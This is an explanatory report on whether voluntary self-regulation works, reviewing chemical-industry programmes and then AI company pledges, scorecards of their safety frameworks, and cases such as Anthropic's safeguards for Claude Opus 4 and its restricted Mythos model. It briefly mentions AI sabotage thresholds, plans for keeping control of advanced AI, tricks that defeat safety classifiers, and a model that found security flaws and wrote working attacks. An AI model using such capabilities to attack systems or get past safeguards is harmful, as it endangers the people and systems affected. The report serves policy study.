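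The method assumes that a company such as Dow does not apply what it learns in New Jersey to its plants in Louisiana. If it does, the method would make Responsible Care look better at cutting pollution than it was, so this flaw can't explain a rise in pollution. The size of the rise is less certain. In the earlier version of the study, which covered fewer plants, there was no overall difference between members' plants and others, and only some of the analyses showed a rise, of 7–9%.

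A rise may occur because membership works as a kind of insurance. King and Lenox point out that a company facing a claim for environmental damage can cite its membership as evidence that it followed accepted practice. The company may take less care once outsiders watch it less closely. Neither pair of researchers observed managers doing this, so the explanation is a guess.

### Fewer accidents, for a while

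Responsible Care also covered workplace safety, where the results suggest the opposite. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years. It counted accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital, which companies had to report to the federal workplace-safety agency.

Members' plants had 1.59 of these accidents a year for every 100 plants, compared with 1.12 at other plants. But the researchers estimated that members would have had 4.31 without the programme and 1.32 with it, a reduction of 69%.

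This estimate also needed a reason for joining that did not itself affect accidents, and the researchers found one in air-pollution law. A company that the law already forces to cut its hazardous emissions gives up little by making a similar promise under Responsible Care, so it is more likely to join for the good publicity. The law should affect accidents only through membership, because equipment that cleans a plant's exhaust does not stop workers from falling or tanks from overheating.

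The 69% figure implies that, without the programme, members' plants would have been almost four times as dangerous as other plants, partly because of factors missing from the data. When the researchers instead compared members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, they found a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, or roughly 30%.

The larger estimate is also statistically weak. The slides *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents* report it as significant only at the 10% level, meaning that a programme with no effect would produce a result this strong up to one time in ten. The estimated effect on fatal accidents could not be distinguished from zero. The data included only 304 accidents in 23,780 plant-years (a plant-year is one plant followed for one year). Responsible Care probably did make plants safer in this period, but these data can't establish by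 how much.

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran explain the different results for accidents and pollution by what each costs the company. An accident brings liability claims and higher insurance premiums, and preventing one may mostly require managers' attention. Under Responsible Care, chief executives had to sign an annual report on safety and the environment and face other chief executives at regional meetings. Workers also had good reason to cooperate. Cutting pollution usually meant buying equipment or redesigning a process, and it saved the company little because no law limited some of the chemicals.

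The programme seems to have worked where companies stood to gain from keeping their promises. By the same logic, an AI pledge should do more to prevent the theft of a company's models, which hurts the company, than to prevent misuse that mainly hurts people outside it.

The gain in safety either didn't last or was no longer detectable. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, applied a similar method to 1995–2010 and found no significant reduction in members' accidents. They suggest that the benefit was limited to the early years and early members, or that the rest of the industry caught up. According to Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, laws and regulations covered 13% of Responsible Care's original activities in 1988 and 75% in 2002, which left the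 programme less to add to what companies already had to do.

### What outside certification added

Critics often blamed Responsible Care's weak results on the lack of outside checks. Li and colleagues report that in 1992 a public-interest group telephoned 192 participating facilities with nine questions about policies that the programme required them to make public. Only 58% responded, and 17% of those answered every question.

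From 2005 the association required every member to pass an audit by an independent firm and to renew its certificate every three years. Because the requirement began on a known date and applied only to members, researchers could compare how members and non-members changed afterwards. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) made this comparison for emissions at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010, and *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made it for accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years. Neither study found a statistically discernible effect.

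The auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting goals and measuring progress towards them. They did not require any particular level of emissions, so a company with modest goals could pass. Certification under the AI standard ISO/IEC 42001 has the same limit.

### Public targets, certificates and late joiners

In 1991 the EPA launched the 33/50 programme, which aimed to cut national releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. About 1,300 companies agreed to take part. Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick*, note that companies had no individual targets and faced no penalty for refusing or dropping out. The EPA offered participants good publicity and a chance to share information about cutting pollution.

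Releases of the chemicals covered by the 33/50 programme halved one year ahead of schedule, but the goal counted every reduction since 1988, three years before the programme began. The National Academies reported that releases had fallen by 33% by 1991, and that a government audit found participants had started cutting well before the programme launched. Two of the chemicals also damaged the ozone layer, and an international treaty was already phasing them out. The programme therefore doesn't explain the whole fall, just as the White House commitments don't explain the outside testing that OpenAI was already doing.

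Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, tried to isolate the programme's effect in the chemical industry. After correcting for which companies chose to join, they found that participation significantly reduced toxic releases in 1991–93. Participation also lowered companies' immediate return on investment, which suggests that they spent real money on it, but raised their expected long-run profits.

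Later studies cast doubt on whether the 33/50 programme reduced releases. Vidovic and Khanna (2007), as reviewed in Bi and Khanna's *Impact of EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program on Toxic Releases* (2008), studied a wider set of industries, and the effect disappeared once they allowed for general trends and for cuts that companies had made before the programme. Vidovic and Khanna's 2011 study compared 2,034 facilities within 197 participating companies and found that facilities that had made their own commitment to 33/50 did not cut releases more than those that had not. This comparison would miss any cuts that a company ordered at all its plants after joining.

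In a preliminary draft, Bi and Khanna studied 12,463 facilities, including those of companies that never joined. They found that participating facilities cut their releases faster, but that the reductions came from those that joined in the first year. Facilities that joined later did not do significantly better than non-participants.

Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2010) studied Climate Challenge, a late-1990s programme in which US electric utilities made voluntary agreements with the Department of Energy to limit greenhouse gases. They found that participants as a group did not cut emissions more than other utilities, although early joiners did. Late joiners' participation was largely symbolic.

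Early joiners may differ from late joiners partly because the EPA invited the largest polluters first, and those companies had the most pollution to cut and the most bad publicity to fear. Late joiners could also benefit from a reputation that earlier members had earned for the programme. A growing list of signatories is therefore poor evidence that a pledge is working, and an average across all signatories can hide a real effect among the first to sign.

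The most favourable results concern ISO 14001, an environmental-management standard from one of the two bodies that later published ISO/IEC 42001. A facility sets up a system for managing its environmental impact and usually has an outside auditor certify it. Potoski and Prakash, in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, cite initial costs from $25,000 to over $100,000 per facility, far more than the cost of signing a pledge. They studied about 3,700 US facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act and found that certification improved compliance with the law, after accounting for each facility's earlier record and the possibility that law-abiding facilities are keener to join.

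In a second study of over 3,000 facilities, *Covenants with weak swords* (2005), Potoski and Prakash found that certified facilities also cut emissions more than uncertified ones. They suspect that audits deter deliberate violations and that the management system catches violations caused by ignorance.

Not every study has found that ISO 14001 certification lowers emissions. Vidovic and colleagues cite a 2005 study by King and others in which certification gave outsiders information about a facility's management but was not correlated with lower emissions. Responsible Care also modelled its certification on ISO 14001, with no measurable gain. Facilities choose whether to seek ISO 14001 certification, whereas the chemical association required certification of every member, including any that wanted only the certificate. This may explain the difference. If so, some of ISO 14001's apparent success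 reflects which facilities chose to certify, a selection effect the researchers could not remove.

### The conditions that go with real effects

None of these programmes had much power to punish members. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which US nuclear operators founded after the Three Mile Island accident, has more power over its members. Its teams, which include staff from other operators, inspect and rate each plant, and the industry's mutual insurer considers the ratings when setting premiums. King and Lenox, writing in 2000, add that INPO had twice shown its assessment of a plant to the federal nuclear regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

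Joseph Rees judged in a detailed study of INPO that it had been highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. He gave some of the credit to the regulator, which he called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Government regulation also limited competition between operators, an advantage that AI developers don't have. INPO may well be the most effective programme described here, but the evidence comes from a case study with no comparison group. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger observe that almost every company in a concentrated industry tends to adopt a programme at the same time, which makes its effect hard to identify.

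| Programme | Who checked members | Cost of falling short | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care before 2005 | Members themselves, with voluntary peer review from 1996 | None in practice | Pollution the same or worse; accidents probably fewer at first |
| Responsible Care from 2005 | Outside auditors, who checked management systems | Possible loss of membership | No discernible change in pollution or accidents |
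| 33/50 | Anyone, using public figures on emissions | None | Disputed; strongest among early joiners |
| ISO 14001 | Usually outside auditors, who check management systems | Loss of the certificate | Better legal compliance; mixed but mostly favourable results on emissions |
| INPO | Inspection teams that include other operators' staff | Higher premiums; possible action by the regulator | Safer plants, according to a case study |

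Outside inspection made no measurable difference to Responsible Care, so it doesn't seem to be enough on its own. King and Lenox suggest that programmes may need explicit penalties administered by "informed outsiders", who are independent of the industry and know enough to tell good performance from bad. They list regulators, independent certifiers, campaign groups and the press as candidates. The Tuck School of Business adds that effective programmes give members a forum to negotiate new rules as circumstances change.

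A credible regulator may matter more than penalties within the programme. ISO 14001's own sanctions were weak, but the facilities in Potoski and Prakash's studies were already subject to the Clean Air Act. Short and Toffel (2010) studied American plants under the same law and found that companies were more likely to keep their promises to regulate themselves when regulators inspected them heavily. Companies were less likely to follow through if they had poor records or had made the promise under an explicit threat.

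Insurers might do some of a regulator's work. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*, argues that insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's monitoring outweighs the carelessness that being insured encourages. For AI, Trout favours a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, that covers a few major developers for catastrophic risks, and thinks creating one would require a legal mandate. Trout works for a company in the AI insurance business, though it did not fund the research.

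The remaining condition is that companies should benefit from keeping the promise, as chemical companies did from preventing accidents. Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time, and the programmes differ in many other ways, so the evidence that each condition matters by itself is only suggestive.

### Why nobody has done this for AI companies

Nobody appears to have published a comparable study of AI companies that tracks signatories and non-signatories before and after a pledge. The closest studies, such as *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), score companies' public disclosures against their promises.

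One obstacle to measuring the effect of AI safety pledges is the small number of companies. King and Lenox studied about 1,500, whereas sixteen first signed the Seoul commitments. If serious AI incidents were as rare as serious accidents at chemical plants, about 1.3 a year for every 100 plants, sixteen companies would have about two in ten years. If incidents were ten times as common, there would be about twenty, and a pledge that prevented 30% of them would prevent six, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Counting models instead of companies would help less than it seems, because the same managers decide how to test all of a company's models.

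Most of the leading American developers signed the White House commitments on the same day, so there are few similar non-signatories to compare them with. Researchers face the same difficulty with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

AI also has no equivalent of the EPA's inventory, which requires every large enough plant to report the same chemicals by the same rules. Counting incidents in the news would be misleading because journalists write more about famous companies, which are also the most likely to have signed. A company that searches hard for problems and admits to them would look worse than one that does neither. King and Lenox had a similar but milder concern that careful reporting might have made Responsible Care's members seem to pollute more than they did. They thought a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries.

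The lack of a baseline may be the hardest problem to fix, because nobody can go back and collect one. King and Lenox had emissions data for three years before Responsible Care took effect. The White House commitments came eight months after the release of ChatGPT, too soon for anyone to have comparable records of how companies tested their models. The products have changed too. A developer that sold a chatbot in 2023 may now sell agents that can use other people's accounts, so incidents could rise after a pledge even if the company has become more careful.

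Researchers may still be able to learn something from a few companies by comparing practices within each one. They could compare testing that a pledge covers, such as whether a model helps people make biological weapons, with similar testing that the pledge leaves out. If the covered testing improved more after the company signed, the pledge probably had something to do with it. This would require dated records of both kinds of testing from before and after the signing, and most of those records are inside the companies.

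## Scorecards based on company documents

Several groups of researchers, lacking companies' internal records, have built scorecards from what companies choose to publish. They list what a company promised, or what they think it should promise, then award points for evidence they find in its reports and policies. One scorecard covers the White House commitments, another covers the safety frameworks that followed the Seoul summit, and a third covers the general safety record of nine leading developers.

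### The White House commitments

The White House document of July 2023 lists eight commitments in three pages. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined the original seven signatories that September, and Apple signed in July 2024.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, 2025) scores all sixteen companies that made the commitments on thirty yes-or-no indicators, each quoted from the text of the commitments.

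| Commitment | What the companies promised | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Test models for dangerous abilities, using staff and outside experts | 3 | 35% |
| Information sharing | Tell other companies and governments about risks | 4 | 53% |
| Model weight security | Protect a model's weights (its trained parameters) from thieves and insiders | 3 | 17% |
| Third-party reporting | Reward outsiders who find flaws | 2 | 34% |
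| Watermarking | Mark AI-made audio and images so that people can identify them | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | Publish models' abilities, limits and safety tests | 7 | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | Empower safety teams, advance safety research, protect privacy and children | 4 | 55% |
| Society's greatest challenges | Support work on problems such as climate change and cancer, and educate the public | 3 | 35% |

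It was unclear which models the promises covered. The July 2023 version applied only to models more powerful than GPT-4 and everything else then on the market, so a signatory whose models never surpassed GPT-4 could argue that the promises did not apply to it. The September version covered far more models because it applied to any model more powerful than the company's own best. Wang and colleagues scored each company on its flagship model at the end of 2024, whichever version it had signed, so a zero does not always mean that the company broke a promise.

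### How a company earned a point

One indicator comes from a line in which companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams". The White House didn't define "empowering", so the researchers gave a company the point if it identified such a team and its documents showed that the team had adequate resources, the authority to deal with risks, or both.

Microsoft had a responsible AI council but got no point, because nothing it published showed that the council empowered a safety team. Amazon described training employees to think about fairness and privacy, but also got no point. Only Google and Inflection earned the point. Both had made trust and safety assessments part of their model launch process and had authorised their teams to use a full range of tools against malicious users.

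Another scorer might well have given Microsoft the point. Two researchers independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 76% of them. The whole group settled the rest by discussion.

OpenAI came first with 25 of 30 points, or 83%. Anthropic had 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, and Amazon and Meta 67% each. Apple came last with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence. The average was 53%, or 52% in the abstract of the published conference version.

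The least demanding indicators covered things companies would have done anyway for marketing, such as describing what their models could do, which all sixteen did. Only seven showed that their own staff red-teamed their models, and only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that the testing covered every kind of risk on the White House's list. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

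The 92% for watermarking is misleading because companies that make no audio or image models, including Anthropic, automatically received all four points. Without the watermarking indicators, Anthropic would score 77% and OpenAI 81%.

Nvidia's 50% score also depends on automatic points. It received 15 points, including four for watermarking that its flagship models didn't need and one for belonging to a government-run consortium on AI safety, which all sixteen companies had joined. It received six of the seven points for public reporting and had an internal red team, but got nothing for securing model weights, rewarding people who find flaws, or sharing information with other companies or governments. Leaving the four watermarking points out of both its score and the maximum would lower its result to 42%.

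### What a zero means

Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, included a promise to publish anything. A company that kept the other seven without disclosing it would get no points for them. The researchers also ignored leaks, journalism and outside analysis, reasoning that it was fairer to let companies control their own scores. The scores therefore measure disclosure at least as much as conduct.

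The problem is worst for weight security, where the average was 17% and eleven companies had zero. Describing defences in detail may help a thief, so a careful company has a reason not to publish them. The commitment also made little sense for signatories that largely don't develop models. Both figures are uncertain because Palantir has a zero in the headline results but full marks in the same paper's detailed scores. Full marks would raise the average to 23% and leave ten companies with zero.

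A score of zero for third-party reporting is more informative, because a company that pays outsiders to find flaws has to tell them about the reward. If the researchers found no sign of such a scheme, there probably wasn't one. Eight companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Apple, scored zero on this commitment.

Companies sometimes gave generous accounts of their own compliance. Meta claimed to have met the commitment on information sharing by publishing material about its models, which Wang and colleagues had already counted as public reporting. Salesforce cited its programme of rewards for finding security flaws without specifying whether the programme covered its AI systems. The researchers were lenient elsewhere, giving Meta the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

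The scorecard has no scores from before the companies signed, so it can't show that signing changed anything. The researchers searched for evidence dating back to the start of 2023, six months before the first signatures, and gave full credit for practices a company already had. For example, Nvidia earned its safety research point for an open-source toolkit for building safer chatbots, which appears to be the tool it released in April 2023, five months before it signed.

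### Forum members and early signatories

The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum: its four founders, plus Amazon and Meta, which joined in May 2024. Members averaged 74% and the other ten companies 41%. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed in September. These averages don't establish that membership improves practice, or that companies improve the longer they are committed.

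Part of the gap comes from how the scorecard awards points. Forum members received two points because of their membership, one for sharing information with other companies and one for belonging to a body that shares information about risks. Leaving both indicators out for every company only narrows the gap from 34 points to about 30.

The advantage of early signatories disappears when Forum members are excluded, although that leaves only one company. Six of the seven companies in the July group are Forum members, and the seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, which is below the September group's average.

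The simplest explanation is selection. The Forum's founders included the developers that the White House approached first, and they already had the most capable models and the staff to test them. OpenAI, for instance, was using outside testers before it promised to. Wang and colleagues similarly suspect that the first group's existing business practices fit the commitments better, because both groups had more than fifteen months to publish evidence.

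The Forum could still have helped. It has published technical reports on how to implement safety frameworks, partly to make voluntary commitments easier to keep. Amazon and Meta, which had been members for only seven months at the end of 2024, scored lowest of the six. Membership may have gradually improved practice, but the same pattern could arise if the most careful companies had founded the Forum and less careful ones had joined later.

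### Who published a framework after Seoul

The Seoul commitments are easier to check because they required a specific document by a set date. Under the text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), signatories would publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. They would also publicly explain why if they later changed their approach.

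*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) lists the main promises. Companies would assess the risks of their models before release and, "as appropriate", during training. They would set thresholds for intolerable risk and describe what they would do if a model reached one. In the extreme case, they would not develop or release a model at all. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed this last promise but told Computer Weekly that regulation would have to accompany it (*AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*).

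The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page recorded new signatories in February 2025, bringing the total from sixteen to twenty. Twelve of them had published a framework by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

METR's list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names the eight companies that had not. Six had published nothing of the kind: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung's document covered AI that runs on its devices. Mistral and Zhipu AI (now called Z.ai) still had no framework in June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline. Nobody seems to have published a full count since METR's.

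Twelve of the twenty companies published a framework, a poor record for a promise that a company could keep by putting a document on its website. It is still some of the better evidence that a pledge changed something. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published their frameworks before the summit, so the pledge didn't cause those. The other nine appeared afterwards. Some of these companies might have published anyway, especially once legislators in Europe and California began to require frameworks, but it seems unlikely that all nine would have.

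METR checked each of the twelve frameworks for nine common elements. Nine frameworks, all but Naver's, Cohere's and Nvidia's, contained capability thresholds, which describe what a model would have to be able to do before the company tightened its safeguards. Eight of those nine also contained conditions for halting release, but only six (Anthropic's, OpenAI's, Google DeepMind's, Meta's, G42's and Microsoft's) contained conditions for halting development as well. So about a third of the signatories had published something close to what the Seoul text described, and by July 2026 four of those six had weakened their pause commitments.

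METR recorded whether a framework had an element and didn't judge the element's quality. The count may also be slightly harsh, because a company could define intolerable risk without listing capabilities. Nvidia, for example, sorts its models by their capabilities, intended use and how independently they act. METR found that Nvidia's framework had conditions for halting development but none for halting release, and no schedule for testing.

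### What the frameworks commit companies to

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates companies' risk management, examined the twelve documents much more closely in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They gave each company a percentage score on each of 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, then weighted the results. The criteria cover identifying, analysing and reducing risks, and deciding who is responsible.

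Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%.

Even the best practice fell furthest short in analysing risk. In an established industry, a company would begin by setting a risk tolerance, the largest risk it is willing to accept, stated as a probability and a severity. In an invented example, a developer might accept no more than a one-in-a-million chance each year that its model would help someone kill a thousand people. It would then choose a test result that would indicate a model was approaching this limit, and name the safeguards required if a model reached that result. An outsider could check each step. All twelve companies scored below 25% on setting a tolerance, and their thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them measurably.

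Most companies also scored close to zero on looking for unknown risks. Their frameworks list known risks, such as biological weapons and hacking, but give no procedure for noticing new ones. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic described in any detail an executive responsible for risk.

Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks leave important decisions open. A company "may consider" pausing development, for instance, but the document doesn't specify who could require it to. Several companies measure the risk of their models against what competitors have already released, so if one company lowers its standards, others can follow without breaking their own rules. The Paris Call's developers used similar qualifiers when they promised to support independent evaluation.

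Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that comparing a three-year-old practice with aviation may be unfair, so they also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it matched the best of the twelve frameworks on every criterion. If one company scored 50% on audits and nothing on risk officers, and another the reverse, each would average 25%, but a company that copied the best of both would average 50%. The peer ceiling across all 65 criteria was 54%, three times the median score.

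This figure is harder for companies to dismiss than the 18% because it includes only practices that an AI developer has already put in writing, which competitors can't easily call impossible. The gap was widest for responsibility, where the ceiling was 75% and the median 20%. Practices in that category, such as naming a risk officer or commissioning an audit, require no scientific breakthrough. For risk analysis, the ceiling was only 39%, which suggests that some of the methods don't exist yet.

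The ratings apply only to the text of the companies' documents. Stelling and colleagues list this as a limitation, and add that the scoring is subjective and that they checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. A company could double its score by improving the wording of its document without changing its practices, while a company that tests its models thoroughly could score 10% if it describes the process too vaguely. Stelling and colleagues conclude that frameworks may be more useful to companies improving their own procedures than to outsiders trying to hold them to account.

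### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, uses a wider range of evidence. For the fourth edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside reviewers graded nine companies. The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six categories: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities), governance, and information sharing.

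The evidence includes the companies' own documents, a 35-question survey of the companies, news reports and outside tests of models' safety. For each category, reviewers read the evidence, decided for themselves which indicators mattered most, and gave each company a single letter grade on the American scale instead of scoring each indicator. Each company's overall score is the average of its six category scores.

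| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Score (maximum 4.3) | Signed at Seoul? | Has a framework? | Answered the survey? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | No | No | No |
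| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | Yes | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | No | No | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | Yes | No | No |

Four companies' grades fell between the two editions, and only Meta's rose. The top three kept their order. They had also kept it in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which came out in December 2025 and covered eight companies.

The falls in grades are weaker evidence of declining practice than they look. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02, so its new grade may reflect a tiny change. The institute also added a reviewer and two indicators, on serious incidents and military use. Under the new indicators, companies lose marks for events that earlier editions may have given less weight. In the category for current harms, reviewers cited lawsuits alleging that OpenAI's and Google's products had contributed to suicides.

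Existential safety was the weakest category. Anthropic and OpenAI got the best grade, a D+, and six of the nine companies failed. Reviewers gave the leaders some credit for their research but thought none had a credible plan.

The index provides more evidence than the other two scorecards on whether companies carry out their procedures. Reviewers found that no company had run human uplift trials (controlled experiments on how much a model helps people do something dangerous) on the flagship models they examined. Almost none had obtained an independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how outside testing related to its internal use of a model, and it completed that testing only after a period of broad internal use. This doesn't breach the White House commitment, which concerned public releases.

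Meta's case shows why scorecards need to mark documents and conduct separately. Its whistleblower policy, which it shared through the survey, was reasonable as written, but reviewers marked the company down because it had enforced an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticising it.

### Objections to the index

The institute campaigns on AI risk as well as grading companies. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that it has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic risk, and that several reviewers share its concerns, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell, David Krueger and Tegan Maharaj. The index also credits companies for endorsing an October 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be safe, though a careful company could reasonably disagree with that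 call.

Strict reviewers lower every company's grades, so this objection weakens the claim that the whole industry is failing more than it weakens the ranking. Going by the letter grades, the top four and bottom three companies would stay in the same order if existential safety were left out. Bias for or against particular companies is harder to rule out, because the institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential. Favouritism towards early supporters seems unlikely, though, since Elon Musk was one, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), and his company xAI received an F.

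Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the approach penalises open-source efforts. Its customers can download its models, adapt them and add the safety controls they need, so Mistral thinks it shouldn't decide what is safe for everyone else. It also argued that outsiders can scrutinise open models, which a handful of companies working in private don't allow. The company made a similar point to the news agency AFP, in a report that eNCA published as *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns*.

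The complaint has some merit. One indicator asks whether a company stops customers from removing a model's safeguards through further training, and doing so is very difficult once customers have the weights. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai also release open models, and all three finished in the bottom five. But Alibaba and Z.ai scored more than twice as high as Mistral, so openness can't explain all of Mistral's result. Releasing a model's weights also doesn't prevent a company from answering the survey or publishing a safety framework, which Mistral had promised to do at Seoul.

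Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at companies and that more than half now took part. If he is right, the grading itself may be changing practice. However, Tegmark has an interest in believing this, and filling in a questionnaire is a small change in practice. xAI responded to the previous edition but not to this one.

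### What earns a high score

| | White House scorecard | SaferAI ratings | AI Safety Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 16 signatories | 12 with published frameworks | 9 leading developers |
| Evidence | Companies' own publications, to the end of 2024 | The text of the frameworks | Publications, news reports, outside tests and a survey, to June 2026 |
| Method | 30 yes-or-no indicators | 65 weighted criteria | Letter grades from seven reviewers |
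| Highest score | OpenAI, 83% | Anthropic, 34% | Anthropic, C+ |
| Furthest that the evidence reaches | Procedures, and tests on particular models | Published commitments | Tests on particular models, and some harms |
| How to gain without changing practice | Publish what the company already does | Rewrite the framework | Answer the survey or sign another pledge |

OpenAI's 83% and Anthropic's 34% can't be compared directly because the scales have little in common. Wang and colleagues gave a point when a company met the minimum they thought a vague promise required, while Stelling and colleagues scored documents on how close they came to the standards of a nuclear plant.

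The scorecards also differ in how they treat missing information. Wang and colleagues gave eleven companies zero for weight security because those companies had published nothing about it. This can lower a company's score by up to three points out of thirty. The institute left weight security out of its scorecard on the grounds that companies rarely disclose enough for anyone to judge.

Anthropic ranks first in both the SaferAI ratings and the index, but this is less reassuring because the two results are not independent. The institute used SaferAI's indicators for safety frameworks and some of its evidence, although the institute's own reviewers decided the grades. Anthropic also publishes more than most companies, which earns points on all three scorecards.

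The index is particularly hard to use as evidence that pledges work, because signing pledges raises a company's grade. Its indicators include signing the European Union's code of practice for AI developers and keeping to the Seoul commitments. Companies without their own framework gained a little in the frameworks category for signing relevant commitments, which one reviewer dismissed as "generic and used only as a reference".

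Even with that advantage, signatories don't clearly do better. The seven companies in the index that signed at Seoul average 1.45, and the two that didn't, Alibaba and DeepSeek, average 0.67. Nearly all of the gap comes from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which had frameworks before they signed. The other four signatories average 0.80, and Alibaba outscored two of them. With so few companies, one grade could change the result, but this is roughly what we would expect if companies with stronger safety practices were more likely to sign.

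## Case records: promises kept, delayed and rewritten

Publishing a better safety framework requires little sacrifice from a company, but keeping a promise can delay a launch, lose customers or take months of engineering. Cases where a promise conflicted with a company's plans are therefore better evidence about its practice than its documents are. Eight such cases between March 2025 and September 2026 are documented well enough to compare. In four, the company added safeguards or held a model back. In two it was late with a document, and in two it rewrote the promise.

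### Stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, consisted mostly of if-then promises. If a model crossed a stated level of capability, the company would apply a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-2 applied to the models of the time. ASL-3 was mainly for models that could help people with modest resources and expertise make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic also committed to pause development and release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, an AI policy research centre.

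In May 2025, Anthropic was about to release Claude Opus 4 and could not establish whether the model had crossed the threshold in the ASL-3 rule. Because of this doubt, it released the model with the ASL-3 safeguards switched on. These included classifiers, separate AI systems that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous ones. Anthropic (2026) described this kind of doubt as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low, but those tests aren't enough to show that the risk is high. Laboratory trials take so long that more powerful models are out before the results arrive.

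Of the eight cases, this is the best evidence that a promise changed practice. Anthropic had written the rule 20 months earlier, no law required the safeguards, and the company says the policy pushed it to develop better classifiers. But Anthropic has a stake in that account. It also describes the cost of the safeguards as reasonable, so the case does not show what it would have done if they had been expensive.

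The multi-company pledges explain less of the change in company practice. At Seoul in May 2024, Anthropic promised governments that it would set risk thresholds and act on them, but it had already made that promise on its own. The 2023 White House commitments covered testing for dangerous abilities but did not specify what a company should do about a worrying result.

Eight days before it released Opus 4, Anthropic also narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which is meant to stop people stealing a model's weights. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that until 14 May 2025 the standard explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats it covered, and that from then on it excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that a biological attack becomes more likely when many people can use an unguarded model,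 and that this is more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the safeguards than through theft by one of a few skilled employees. The reasoning is plausible, but a company that had found it couldn't meet the old standard in time would also have wanted to narrow it that week, and outsiders can't tell which motive led to the change.

Anthropic also credits its policy with influencing competitors, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. OpenAI published its framework in December 2023, which is consistent with that claim. Google DeepMind published its own in May 2024, a few days before the Seoul summit, so it could just as easily have been responding to the summit.

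### Models held back in 2026

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos in April 2026 because of its hacking abilities. According to the Future of Life Institute, the model had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws across nearly every major operating system and browser, and could write working attacks on them, sometimes for under $50 a run.

It is hard to find a promise that required Anthropic's handling of Mythos. Version 3.0 of the company's policy, which took effect six weeks before it announced Mythos, set thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, but not for hacking. Unless a revision on 2 April added one, Anthropic was using its general judgement about risk rather than applying a rule.

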